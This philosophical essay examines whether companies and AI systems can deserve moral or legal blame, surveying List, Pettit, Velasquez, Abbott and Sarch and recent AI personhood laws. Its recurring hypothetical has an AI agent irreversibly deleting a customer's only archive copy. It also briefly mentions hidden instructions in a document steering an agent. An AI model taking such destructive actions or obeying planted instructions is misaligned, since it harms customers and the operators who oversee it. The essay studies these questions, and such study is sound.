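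The ability to judge is a harder requirement to meet, and some companies may lack it. If every proposal to the hosting company's board must include an assessment of the risk to customers, and an unfavorable assessment can stop the proposal, then the company can judge its choices and act on its judgment. This is much less clear if its procedures only ever consider cost. List thinks a company can have procedures that let it judge its choices, but whether it does depends on how people have designed it.

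Awkwardly, this means the ferry company might have been too badly organised to deserve blame. List responds that governments should license companies for dangerous work only if they can show that they meet the conditions for deserving blame. Under that rule, this company should never have been running ferries. He and Pettit also suggest holding such groups responsible in the hope that they will become responsible, as parents do with teenagers. Both are sensible policies, but neither shows that the ferry company deserved blame in 1987.

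Control looks like the hardest condition for a company to meet, because a company acts only through people. Pettit answers by comparing the company to water boiling in a sealed flask until the glass cracks. A particular molecule strikes the weak spot, but the temperature of the water made it almost certain that some molecule would. Likewise, a particular employee erases the second copies, but the company's orders and rotas made it almost certain that someone would, even if she had called in sick. The company therefore controls whether the copies get erased, even though the employee controls whether she is the one who erases them.

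The analogy works for routine conduct but not for one-off acts. It does not fit the Sun-Diamond lobbyist, who cheated his own employer, unless something about the company made such a scheme likely. On this view, a company is to blame for what its procedures would have produced no matter who held the job. This view is close to Bant's theory of systems intentionality and does not support *respondeat superior*.

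### The intentional stance

The argument so far assumes that a company's "goals" are real. Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to predict what a thing will do bears on this assumption. For a chess computer, you could take the *physical stance* and calculate what the current in its circuits will do, or the *design stance* and work out what its program will do if it runs as intended. In practice it is much easier to take the *intentional stance*, where you assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and expect the move a sensible player would make in its position.

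Dennett thought that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of a thing's behaviour, the thing really has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact to discover. John Searle replied that we also call a dry lawn thirsty, and that describing something *as if* it had a mind does not give it one. Dennett answered that the stance picks out real patterns. He imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's office. If they did not see the stockbroker as someone who wanted to buy 500 shares in General Motors, they would miss that countless different movements of fingers or lips would have placed the same order.

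List applies similar reasoning to groups. He argues that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without attributing goals to them. Economists treat firms as trying to maximise profit, and models of the Cold War represented the United States and the Soviet Union as players with aims and with beliefs about each other. If we need to assume a property to explain something scientifically, we have reason to believe the property is real, unless other evidence defeats it. Physicists believe in forces for much the same reason.

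Spiegel disputes that we need to assume a group has goals of its own. She compares talk of group goals to the laws of thermodynamics, which are convenient but which physicists can in principle replace with a far longer account of individual particles. She prefers the work of the anthropologist Michael Tomasello, who explains human groups by individuals' ability to share a goal. Early humans who agreed to hunt an antelope each took on a role and knew that the others had done the same. They could form a "we" in this sense without creating a separate being that wanted the antelope.

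Her comparison with thermodynamics supports List's view more than she allows. We can explain a gas's temperature by the motion of its molecules, but the gas still has a temperature and can burn us. A company's drive for profit could be just as real, even if we could trace it all to individuals.

But this does little to help List show that a company can deserve blame. A company's aims may well be functional intentions, since they shape which means it chooses, persist through obstacles such as staff turnover, and guide what it does. The chess computer's aim of winning might pass the same test. Successfully predicting a thing's behaviour from its goals shows at most that it pursues those goals, and we can predict plenty of things this way without thinking that they deserve anything.

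### Only the members act

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, challenged the basis of French's theory in "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do" (1983). He argued that people are morally responsible for an act only if they bring it about themselves, by forming an intention and carrying it out with a body they directly control. A company has no such body. Every movement that makes up a "corporate act" is made by an employee, who has her own intention and could have refused. Even if French were right that the company had an intention, its employees would make the movements, so no single agent would both form the intention and carry it out.

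Velasquez also thought the doctrine was dangerous. If we are content to blame the company, we may let the guilty people inside it escape blame. We may even come to see the company as a larger kind of person whose interests matter more than those of the people who work for it.

In *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), David Rönnegard puts more weight on autonomy. Even if a company can form an intention, nothing happens until a person decides to act on it, and that decision is the person's own. If the hosting company's staff all declined to erase the second copies, the company could respond only through other people, who could also decline. For Rönnegard, a company's moral responsibility can only be metaphorical, though its legal responsibility is real.

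List would reply that a person also acts only through parts. Her muscles and visual cortex contribute to everything she does, but she is the one who does it. Employees, unlike muscles, can refuse. List anticipates this objection and argues that if surgeons replaced part of someone's brain with a device that was itself an agent, we would still attribute her actions to her and not to the device. That seems right if the device just does its job. But employees are more like a device that could weigh up her plans and veto them, and with such a device we might start to wonder whose actions they were.

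Pettit's flask is a better reply to Rönnegard. Each employee is free to refuse, but companies usually get their way because they can offer wages, give orders and hire someone else. The individual choices alone don't explain why they so dependably added up to the result. Velasquez's requirement of a body also seems too strict. We blame a crime boss for a killing he ordered. Velasquez could say that the boss at least used his own body to give the order, but that seems an unlikely reason for blaming him.

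Velasquez's worry that blaming a company lets individuals off remains, and Spiegel gives a modern example. In 2019, US regulators fined Facebook about $5 billion over privacy failures connected with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data from about 87 million users. Spiegel objects that nobody controlled who would bear the cost. An employee who knew nothing could have lost his job when profits dropped, while the decision-makers escaped close examination. She would have companies make individuals responsible for particular tasks in advance, and punish those who fail.

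List and Pettit would blame both the company and its managers, and they think that condemning the company gives its ordinary members a reason to keep an eye on their leaders. Spiegel's complaint is also more about punishment than blame. If a fine would hurt innocent people, that is a reason to redesign it or not impose it, but the company could still deserve it. Naming individuals in advance would not help when each of them does their task properly and the harm comes from how the tasks fit together.

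### Whether blame needs a target that can feel guilty

Amy Sepinwall, a legal philosopher at the Wharton School, grants for the sake of argument that a company can be a moral agent, as French, List and Pettit hold. She argues that it still would not be blameworthy, because blame makes sense only if its target can feel guilt, and companies have no feelings. In *The Unemotional Corporation*, a short essay for the business school website INSEAD Knowledge, she calls companies "monsters" because they cannot appreciate what it is like to be the victim of a wrong and cannot feel bad about committing one. In a passage that Corporate Crime Reporter quotes from her work, she denies that her argument is a "blank check for corporate wrongdoing". She would blame the company's members instead.

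The philosopher Michael McKenna, whose work Shoemaker discusses, makes the related argument that resenting someone is a way of communicating with them. We demand that they take us seriously, and we expect them to understand and respond, perhaps with remorse. Someone who could never feel resentment would not fully grasp ours. McKenna is extremely sceptical that a company, considered apart from the people in it, could take part in such an exchange.

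Shoemaker was living in New Orleans in 2010 when BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing eleven workers and causing a huge oil spill. He recalls that everyone was furious but could not find a target for their anger. Some people boycotted BP petrol stations, but this only hurt independent owners, because BP had sold the stations years before. People could be angry at BP's chief executive, but that would be anger at a human being rather than at the company. Shoemaker thinks that when a company does wrong and none of its members is to blame, the company can seem blameworthy and yet impossible to blame in anger. His solution is that there is more than one kind of responsibility, so a company could have one kind without having the kind that makes anger appropriate.

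In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) respond to the guilt objection. They describe a mental state by its function, argue that moral agency requires only something that serves that function, and then look for it in companies. Their example is Acme, an imaginary maker of industrial chemicals that is committed to making a profit and protecting the environment. If a greener product turns out to be ruinously expensive, Acme may weaken its environmental commitment. If the product sells well, Acme may make the environment more central to its plans. It adjusts its commitments to fit each other and the facts, even if its staff don't share those commitments or have never thought about them. Björnsson and Hess conclude that the commitments function as beliefs and desires and belong to Acme.

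They argue that the same method works for guilt. Suppose the hosting company loses a customer's archive and concludes that it broke a promise. The board keeps returning to the subject. The company apologises, pays more than the contract requires, and changes how it approves deletions. These are most of the things guilt leads a person to do. Companies often do them only to protect their reputations, but we can check for this by looking at how the company behaves when the customer is too small to hurt it and no journalist or regulator would ever find out.

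Sepinwall can answer that none of this is guilt unless it feels painful. Björnsson and Hess admit that some readers will go further and treat their conclusion as a reason to reject the whole approach of defining mental states by what they do. They also claim only that if companies can have the equivalent of beliefs and desires, they can have the equivalent of guilt. Someone who denies that companies can have the equivalent of beliefs and desires need not accept that they can have the equivalent of guilt.

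Sepinwall is probably right about the word "guilt", but it is less obvious that blame depends on being able to feel guilt. If a brain injury left a woman unable to feel guilt, but she understood exactly how she had wronged a friend and set about putting it right, most of us would not think she was beyond blame. *Corporate Moral Credit* makes a similar point about praise, arguing that a company can show direct moral concern through its decision procedures without feeling anything. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, goes further, arguing that any agent we can have a proper conversation with is fit to be held responsible, and that companies qualify.

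The two sides may mean different kinds of blame. If blaming someone means wanting them to suffer for what they did, blaming a company is pointless, because it cannot suffer. If it means demanding an explanation, an admission and a remedy, a well-run company can provide all three. The case for this second kind of blame is fairly good, but it has a drawback. *Zombies Incorporated* argues that we owe ordinary agents a kind of moral concern that we do not owe corporate ones.

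List accepts that difference. He thinks companies are almost certainly not conscious, so they have no rights except those that serve people's interests. A company could then deserve blame even though, unlike a human being, it doesn't matter for its own sake.

### What the case for companies rests on

These arguments depend mostly on a company's human members. A company can judge its choices because people raise moral questions at its meetings, and Björnsson and Hess suggest that it may have access to more moral reasons than any one of them. It can respond to an angry letter because someone reads the letter and knows what anger is. The members' role helps to answer McKenna, but it also lets critics say that the company only borrows its members' understanding.

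A lasting identity matters because blame concerns past actions. A company can answer for a promise long after everyone who made it has left. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) traces this ability to members' willingness to be guided by an authorised spokesperson or an agreed collective voice, which lets the group make and honour commitments.

Blaming a company can serve a purpose because people can reform its procedures. The Australian college that dropped its checks on new students could have restored them, and it would have made sense to demand this even if every manager had been replaced.

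Assets matter least to whether a company can deserve blame. They let it pay compensation and give it something to lose, but those are reasons to make it liable rather than to blame it. A shell company with a bank balance and no staff can owe a customer money even though it cannot understand what it did wrong. List sees no reason in principle why a sophisticated robot could not meet his conditions, but the robot would have no human members to do the understanding for it.

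## The view that an AI system itself could be blamed

A robot's lack of human members need not rule it out as a target for blame, according to List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues that if a well-run company can deserve blame, so could an AI system with the same abilities. He even suggests that we can think of companies as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics. His argument goes roughly like this:

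1. An agent is anything that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its goals in light of what it represents.
2. Some companies and some AI systems are agents in this sense, although neither are human beings.
3. An agent is fit for blame if it can judge its choices morally, has the information to do so, and controls what it does.
4. Some companies meet these conditions, so an agent need not be human to meet them.
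5. Nothing about electronic hardware prevents an AI system from meeting them.
6. An AI system that met them would therefore be fit for blame.

List's conclusion is conditional, and he treats whether any particular AI system qualifies as an empirical question. He thought that the systems of 2021 fell short.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise. If those conditions are enough for blame, anything that meets them is fit for blame, whatever we think about companies. Companies are an example meant to make it believable that something without a brain or feelings could qualify. Sepinwall, who thinks blame requires the capacity to feel guilt, would reject the third premise, and the example would not persuade her because she doesn't think companies are blameworthy either.

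In one respect, an AI system is a better candidate for blame than a company. Velasquez and Rönnegard objected that a company never acts, because its employees make every movement and could have refused. That objection does not apply to the deleted-archive example, where no employee typed the command. List and Pettit also needed a theorem to show that a company's views are not simply its members' views. List sees no need for one here, because people create an AI system but are not parts of it. He compares its creators to parents, whom we don't normally hold responsible for what their adult children do.

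The comparison with parents understates the responsibility of developers, who shape a model's behaviour far more deliberately than parents shape a child's, and then sell its services. But List would still blame people to the extent that they knowingly operated the system, authorised its use or designed it, and any blame for the system would be in addition to theirs.

When it comes to moral understanding, an AI system is a worse candidate for blame than a company, because it has no members to get that understanding from. List replies that different mechanisms might produce the same ability to respond to moral reasons. This shows that a blameworthy machine is possible, but someone would still have to show that a machine has moral understanding, whereas we know where a company's comes from. Current models can discuss at length why deleting a customer's only copy would be wrong, but a good imitation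 of moral judgement would do the same, so only experiments can help to distinguish understanding from imitation.

### When every human was careful

Suppose everyone in the deleted-archive example had taken reasonable care. The developer had tested the model on many similar jobs, the hosting company had followed the developer's advice, and the employee had given a sensible instruction. But the agent deleted the folder after reading in the backup log that there was no other copy, and we would blame a technician who did the same.

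This is a responsibility gap. List uses a stricter definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists only if the harm came from something able to act and a normal human who did the same thing would have been responsible.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines make such gaps unavoidable, because their makers cannot predict what the machines will do and so cannot be responsible for it. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses the makers, and he seems right. A developer that cannot predict its product's behaviour usually knows this and chooses to sell the product anyway. Still, some harm will probably occur even when everyone has been careful.

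As with the ferry disaster, List does not infer from the gap that someone or something must deserve blame. He uses it to argue that governments should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to bear responsibility or a legal representative takes over responsibility for it. Otherwise, companies could hand their riskiest decisions to software and then say that "the algorithm did it".

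Engineers could try to build a morally responsible system by programming moral rules into it or by training it on examples of good decisions. Programming rules makes the system's behaviour easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write down all of morality as rules. Training may bring the system closer to human judgement but makes it harder to verify. Where neither approach is realistic, List would make owners or operators strictly liable, so that they pay for any harm even if they did nothing wrong.

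*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply in the same journal, objects to both parts of this proposal. It argues that requiring AI to be moral is too strict. Software that diagnoses illness could make fewer mistakes than doctors without any sense of right and wrong, and regulators could test it and withdraw it if it became dangerous. The reply also calls AI that can reason "largely conceptual". That description is out of date, but the point about diagnosis still holds, because a tool can be safe without being a moral agent.

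List can answer that he would still allow such software if someone accepted liability for it. The reply's second objection is that this arrangement assumes what it needs to justify. List looked beyond the humans because they were not fully responsible for what the system did, yet his backup plan makes one of them fully liable anyway. Directors run their company and have agreed to legal duties for it, but nobody has a comparable relationship to an AI system until someone is legally assigned to it. The most plausible choice, according to the reply, is whoever already answers for the company that makes the system. In that case the justification comes from ordinary company law rather than from AI agency.

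The reply overstates the unfairness. The hosting company chose to use the agent, profits from it and can insure against its mistakes. Employers already have to pay when staff they chose well are careless, and few people find that outrageous. The reply's alternative, no-fault insurance for medical AI, also makes someone who did nothing wrong pay.

But the reply is right that a liability transfer does not depend on the AI system being an agent. We could make the same arrangement for a dam. The arrangement would get the customer compensated, but it would not settle who deserves blame for the archive.

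### The case for convicting a machine

In 2010 the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy described three ways to assign criminal liability for what an AI system does. A person who uses an AI system to commit a crime could be guilty in the same way as an adult who uses a young child to commit one. A programmer or user could be guilty if the system committed a crime that they should have foreseen. The system itself could be guilty if it met every element of an offence, including the mental element. Hallevy saw "no substantive legal difference" between convicting a company and convicting a machine.

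In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) examine in detail whether an AI system itself could be blamed. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a 2015 art project in which a program had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week on an online black market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. That case was easy because the artists had deliberately released the program on that market. Abbott and Sarch focus on what they call Hard AI Crime, where a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and the law cannot practically identify a culpable human. They imagine a program that buys course materials for Harvard students, learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and kills some of the students.

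They ask whether punishing the machine would do any good, whether it would violate the principles that limit punishment, and whether something else would work better.

Abbott and Sarch think punishing an AI system could do some good. A machine that does not respond to threats cannot be deterred, but its owner can, and destroying a profitable system would give other owners a reason to be careful. By convicting the system, a court could also publicly acknowledge that someone had wronged the victims. Abbott and Sarch are wary of relying on this second benefit, since a popular punishment can still be unjust. The deterrence argument also has little to do with the machine's guilt, because a court could frighten owners by fining them instead.

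The obvious objection in principle is that a machine has no guilty mind. Courts deal with this for companies by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company, but in a Hard AI Crime no human has a guilty mind to attribute, so Hallevy's parallel with companies fails in the cases where it would be most useful. Legislators could create strict liability offences for machines, but even these normally require a voluntary act, and it is unclear whether a machine can perform one.

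Abbott and Sarch's boldest suggestion is that courts could look for a machine's own guilty mind. They understand criminal culpability as behaviour that shows too little regard for interests the law protects. The law could therefore treat a system as culpable if it can take people's interests into account but acts as though they hardly matter. To decide whether the system intended a result, a court could ask whether it monitored its surroundings and adjusted its behaviour to make that result more likely. To decide whether it knew a fact, a court could ask whether it would confirm the fact if asked, and whether it would change its plans if it learned the fact was false.

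These tests give sensible answers in the archive case. If someone had moved the customer's files to another disk, the agent would not have sought them out, because it was only trying to free space on the full one. So it did not intend the customer's loss, though it may have known about it. Abbott and Sarch give a harder example, in which a self-driving car works better when there are fewer shadows on the road and starts hitting pedestrians because they cast shadows. The car has no ill will toward pedestrians, but Abbott and Sarch suspect the law should say it hit them intentionally, as a means to its goal.

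They say that this is legal culpability and do not claim that machines are morally responsible. Someone who wants to show that a machine deserves blame would still need List's argument or one like it.

In the end Abbott and Sarch decide against punishing AI. Courts don't yet have a workable way to establish a machine's state of mind. A machine would also need some form of legal personality before a prosecutor could charge it, and they worry that rights would follow. Legal personality could in theory consist only of duties, but American companies began with few rights and now have a constitutional right to spend money on political speech. Convicting machines might also encourage people to trust them as they would a human.

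Abbott and Sarch's main reason is that other measures would do nearly as much good with fewer drawbacks. They would create new offences for people who carelessly design, test or operate AI, and require every system to have a "Responsible Person", by default the manufacturer or supplier if the system is a commercial product. That person would commit a crime by negligently or recklessly failing to supervise the system. This is a reasonable policy, but if the Responsible Person had supervised the system properly, there would still be nobody to convict unless the law also imposed strict criminal liability, which Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about.

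### What could count as punishing a model

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart defined punishment partly as something "normally considered unpleasant". Abbott and Sarch consider whether a machine that feels nothing could still have interests that punishment harms, as drought harms a plant. On that view, a machine that exists to do a job is worse off if someone stops it from doing that job. This makes the definition of punishment too broad, since uninstalling a word processor would then count as punishing it.

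A more useful test of whether we are blaming an AI system is whether we would treat it the same way if it had caused the same harm innocently. If we would, we are compensating someone or preventing further harm, not blaming the system.

A fine fails this test if a fund pays it. Abbott and Sarch suggest a fund modelled on the US scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines, using money from a tax on vaccines. The customer who lost the archive would get money, which matters a good deal. But the agent has no money to lose, and the fund would pay the same amount if the deletion had been a freak accident.

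Retraining looks more like the rehabilitation of an offender. But it changes every future instance of the model, including those that would never have touched the archive, while the instance that deleted it has probably finished its task and stopped running. Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose any kind of personhood for today's most advanced AI, describe these systems as "swarm-like" in *The Rights Monster* (2026), and it is hard to say which part of a swarm is the offender. In any case, a sensible developer would retrain the model whether the deletion showed disregard for the customer or was just a bug.

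Withdrawing the model, which some lawyers call the "robot death penalty", has the same problem, since regulators also withdraw faulty brakes without blaming them. It would also hurt everyone else who relied on the model. Defenders of the view could reply that prison hurts prisoners' children, but we accept that partly because we think the prisoner deserves to be there, and whether a model can deserve punishment is what's in dispute.

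Only a conviction passes the test, because a court would have no reason to convict a system that had done nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a court might convict a machine without punishing it. The customer would then have an official finding that the deletion was a wrong and not just bad luck. This resembles the kind of blame that seemed to suit companies, in which people demand an explanation, an admission and a remedy. A model can produce an explanation and an admission, though it is unclear how much these would be worth, and someone else would have to pay for the remedy.

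### How lawmakers have responded

In 2017 a report by the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. One critic said that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List replies that manufacturers could still be held responsible if machines became legal persons, just as directors still can be now that companies are legal persons.

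Legislators in several American states have sided with the critics. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that stops government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, and North Dakota and Utah did the same in 2023 and 2024, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. *Tennessee*, the law firm Orrick's guide to that state's AI legislation, reports that a Tennessee law in force since 23 April 2026 excludes AI from the legal meaning of "person".

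Other attempts have made less progress. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Its sponsor says he may bring back some of his ideas. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them personhood. It went to a House committee in October 2025 and was still pending in June 2026. In September 2026, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel announced a bill that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

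The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for reconsidering them as the science changes. It also reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, in a case still undecided in June 2026. Some of the bills also conflate questions that List separates. He thinks consciousness matters to whether a machine has rights of its own, but not to whether it can deserve blame or whether the law should treat it as a person for practical purposes. Even if Ohio's legislators are right that AI feels nothing, that would not settle either of the last two questions.

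The legislators' main worry is more practical. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) quotes the sponsor of that state's bill as wanting to stop people from using AI to "avoid accountability". This is a reasonable aim, but someone who deliberately commits a crime through an AI system is already guilty under ordinary criminal law, just like an adult who uses a child to deliver drugs. The difficult cases are those where no human did anything wrong, and denying personhood to the machine does not by itself settle how a court should decide them.

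The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, started from the concern that there may be harms for which "no natural or legal person is liable" in a July 2025 discussion paper, quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. The Commission raised legal personality for AI as a "perhaps radical" option, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. It doubted that any existing system was advanced enough to warrant this, but expected the idea to come up more often if the technology kept improving. The paper was meant to start a discussion and proposed no change in the law.

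## The view that only humans can be blamed

Legal persons that are not human existed long before AI. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), lists Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments, rivers and companies. She argues that all of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act in the world without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is in a position of responsibility.

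Rajagopalan is writing about enforcement, but a similar difference may matter to blame. Unlike an AI system, a company has people inside it who can understand what it did wrong. Some philosophers and lawyers conclude that blame for what an AI system does should go only to people, either individually or as a company.

### Where the comparison with companies breaks down

Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that companies are not morally responsible for anything they do. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (2019), Vikram Bhargava and Velasquez argue that companies are a poor model for AI because they consist of people and act through people, and AI agents do neither. They leave open whether a machine could deserve blame, but say that anyone who thinks it could should argue for that directly instead of reasoning from companies.

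One of their examples is a system that approves mortgages and discriminates by race because a racist programmer built it. If the programmer gives up his racist beliefs, the system still discriminates. But if all the members of a racist company gave up theirs, they would start removing its racist policies. Today's models are like the mortgage system, since a developer's staff can change their minds without changing the model. Companies can also fail to change, as when the storage company in the earlier example kept following an old voucher policy that no longer fitted its product. But a company's own members can at least notice such a policy and drop it, whereas a model depends on someone outside it to change it.

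List and Pettit argued that blaming a company can also give its members a reason to monitor their leaders. An AI agent has no members to influence. Criticising it may lead its maker to change the design, but Bhargava and Velasquez say that this is criticism of a device, not blame. That seems right, and it applies to current systems as much as to those of 2019.

Bhargava and Velasquez are less convincing when they say that the usual objections to blaming companies do not carry over to AI. Velasquez had worried that blaming a company lets guilty employees escape blame. They see no such danger with an AI agent, because no human takes part in its acts. This doesn't describe the agents that companies now use. In the deleted-archive example, an employee set the task, and the hosting company gave the agent permission to delete files and could have required a person to approve each deletion. Both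 could well escape blame if everyone blamed the agent.

It is also no longer safe to say that AI systems do not consist of agents. A deployer can have one instance divide up a job and hand the parts to others, so that one reads the backup log and another deletes the folder. Knowledge could be as scattered in such a team as it was among the tellers at the Bank of New England. But none of the team's members is human, so they don't supply the moral understanding that a company gets from its staff. Bhargava and Velasquez would have a stronger case if they relied on the absence of humans rather than the absence of agents.

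Another difference they draw makes machines easier to blame than companies. They compare a company to someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he has to commit a crime. A company can do only what its members make it do, so it nearly always has an excuse. An AI agent doesn't depend on its programmers in this way, so it lacks that excuse. The comparison is doubtful because the neuroscientist interferes from outside, while a company's members are part of the company. They are more like a person's own brain, and we don't excuse people because their brains made them act.

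They also object that theories of corporate blame cannot explain when a company has an excuse. If a foreign government had planted a mole in BP and he had caused the oil spill, BP would not be to blame, and a good theory should explain why. Anyone who wants to blame an AI agent would likewise need to explain when it has an excuse. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent reads. If those instructions led the agent to delete the archive, we would probably excuse it, as we would excuse BP. But we would also stop complaining about a thermostat if we learned that someone had tampered with it, so excusing the agent doesn't show that it was ever fit for blame.

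Together these points weaken the argument from companies to machines, but they do not show that only humans can be blamed. An AI system might still meet List's conditions for blame without resembling a company.

### Holding people to a standard of care

Ayres and Balkin think the law can avoid the question of what a machine intends. They use the phrase "risky agents without intentions" for programs that act on people's behalf, as employees do, and may hurt others in doing so.

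Ayres and Balkin give an example from defamation law. Someone asks a chatbot to list a politician's crimes, and it invents several, with dates. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a court looks for malice in the chatbot and finds none, the politician may lose even if the developer was careless.

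Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot as a product with a possibly defective design rather than as a careless journalist. The court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model, filtering its output, warning users and fixing problems as they appeared. Because the user has intentions, ordinary defamation law would still apply, with some adjustments, to anyone who published the list. A user who wrote the prompt to get defamatory material, true or not, would count as acting with malice.

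Ayres and Balkin would drop the search for intent in programs because they see the guilty-mind requirement as a protection for people's liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the defendant had some understanding that his words were threatening. Justice Kagan explained that without this requirement, people who are unsure where the legal line falls may censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program does not need this protection, because it has no political liberty and does not keep quiet for fear of prosecution.

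This argument would still hold if models turned out to have functional intentions, because having an intention does not give something a claim to liberty. It is weaker where the defendant is a person. A developer that might have to pay for careless design could make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all, and users would lose true as well as false information. Ayres and Balkin answer that listeners' interests do not normally change the standard, and that a negligence rule is flexible enough to leave room for useful innovation.

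Their approach also fits compensation better than serious crime. Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. That is a sensible test of whether the hosting company should pay for the lost archive. But if a prosecutor used it to convict the company of destroying the archive on purpose, the company would receive much harsher blame than carelessness deserves.

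A negligence rule also leaves the customer with nothing if everyone was careful, though Ayres and Balkin allow for strict liability in some cases. In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) would prevent that situation by denying autonomous machines freedom of action. They argue that nothing should have this freedom unless it can recognise the same freedom in others and face blame or punishment for violating their rights, and that autonomous machines do not meet these conditions. The hosting company might then need a person to approve every deletion, which would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

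### Motives that someone else instilled

Another argument against blaming machines is that their designers settle in advance the beliefs and desires on which the machines base their choices. Courtenage (2023) makes this argument in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*. He accepts that a machine might choose its own actions, but compares it to a person whom someone has secretly manipulated. If a hypnotist makes a bookkeeper want to steal, the bookkeeper may plan the theft carefully and carry it out willingly, yet we would blame the hypnotist.

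Founders design companies too, so this argument could excuse them as well. Courtenage exempts companies because their choices depend on those of their human members, who have free will. The founders of the hosting company may have set it up to cut costs, but its directors can decide that customers' files matter more, whereas a machine has nobody inside it who can reject its design.

Courtenage argues from manipulation to the opposite conclusion from Bhargava and Velasquez. He holds that a company's members free it from its designers, while they hold that the members manipulate it. His view is more plausible, because members who can argue with each other and change the company's policy look more like its capacity for choice than a threat to that capacity.

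An obvious objection to Courtenage is that nobody chooses their starting motives. Parents try to make their children honest, and we still blame the children when they grow up and cheat. He needs to distinguish upbringing from manipulation, and one possible difference is that a child can later question what her parents taught her. A model can criticise its developer's values in a conversation, but this normally has no lasting effect on the model.

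The comparison with a hypnotist also fits some machine behaviour better than the rest. Developers train models on human writing and then train them further to behave as the developer wants. If the developer had trained the model to protect customers' files and an instance deleted the archive anyway, nobody would have instilled the motive for the deletion, so there would be no manipulator to blame. That alone would not make the agent blameworthy, since a brain tumour can also change someone's motives without a manipulator, and we may excuse that person too. Perhaps the objection should be that the agent had no say in forming its motives, whether or not anyone chose them.

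Courtenage concedes that if designers specified a machine only in very abstract terms, their influence might be weak enough for the machine to be responsible. It is hard to say whether current models qualify. Their developers do not write out each decision in advance, but they put a great deal of effort into shaping the models' character.

### Whether blame needs someone who can feel it

Bhargava and Velasquez ask what it would mean to hold a self-driving car responsible for killing someone. We could punish it by infecting it with a computer virus, but they think this would be about as useful as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado. Blame is supposed to be painful, and when a court punishes a company, somebody feels it, usually the shareholders. Nobody feels it when the target is a current AI agent.

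How much this matters depends on what blame is. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes three kinds of account. In the first, blame is a judgement, which can be unemotional, that someone showed ill will or deserves a low moral grade. In the second, blame involves an emotion such as resentment. The third defines blame by its purpose, which may be to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. If the purpose is remorse, blaming something that cannot feel remorse is pointless. If blame is only a low moral grade, the target's feelings matter much less, although we would still need to know whether the target can have anything like ill will.

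A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, could extend Björnsson and Hess's account of corporate guilt to machines. Today's agents might show some of the behaviour that guilt involves on this account, but even by the functionalist's standard, most of it is missing. An instance that finds out it has deleted the only copy of some files may apologise and try to recover them. Once its task is over, however, it normally does nothing further, and any lasting change depends on a deployer who saves a note for later instances or a developer who retrains the model.

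Some philosophers blame companies even though companies are not conscious, but this gives a defender of machine blame only limited support. Whenever a company does wrong, it includes conscious people who can understand the harm and hear the complaint. An unconscious AI system would have no consciousness anywhere in it, so the example of companies does not show that blaming it makes sense.

The objection would fail if AI systems turned out to be conscious and able to feel guilt. Bhargava and Velasquez allow that future systems may feel guilt. No agreed test exists for machine consciousness, so the view that only humans can be blamed is easier to defend as a claim about present systems than about all possible ones.

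### What exactly we would be blaming

Even if something in an AI system deserved blame for the archive, it is unclear what. It could be the weights (the numbers that make up the model), the instance that issued the command, the persona (the named character that a developer trains a model to present), or the whole product, including the surrounding program, instructions and tools. The table compares these candidates with the hosting company in a case where a human technician had deleted the folder.

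| | Did it choose the folder? | Had it read the backup log? | Is it there a month later? | Can it change in response to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not until someone runs them | No | Yes, unless the developer replaces them | Only if the developer retrains them |
| Instance | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Not after its task ends |
| Persona | Only through an instance | Only through an instance | Yes, if the developer keeps it | Only if the developer changes it |
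| Product | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps with different parts | Only if the companies behind it change it |
| Hosting company | Yes, through its technician | Yes, through its technician | Yes | Yes, through its staff |

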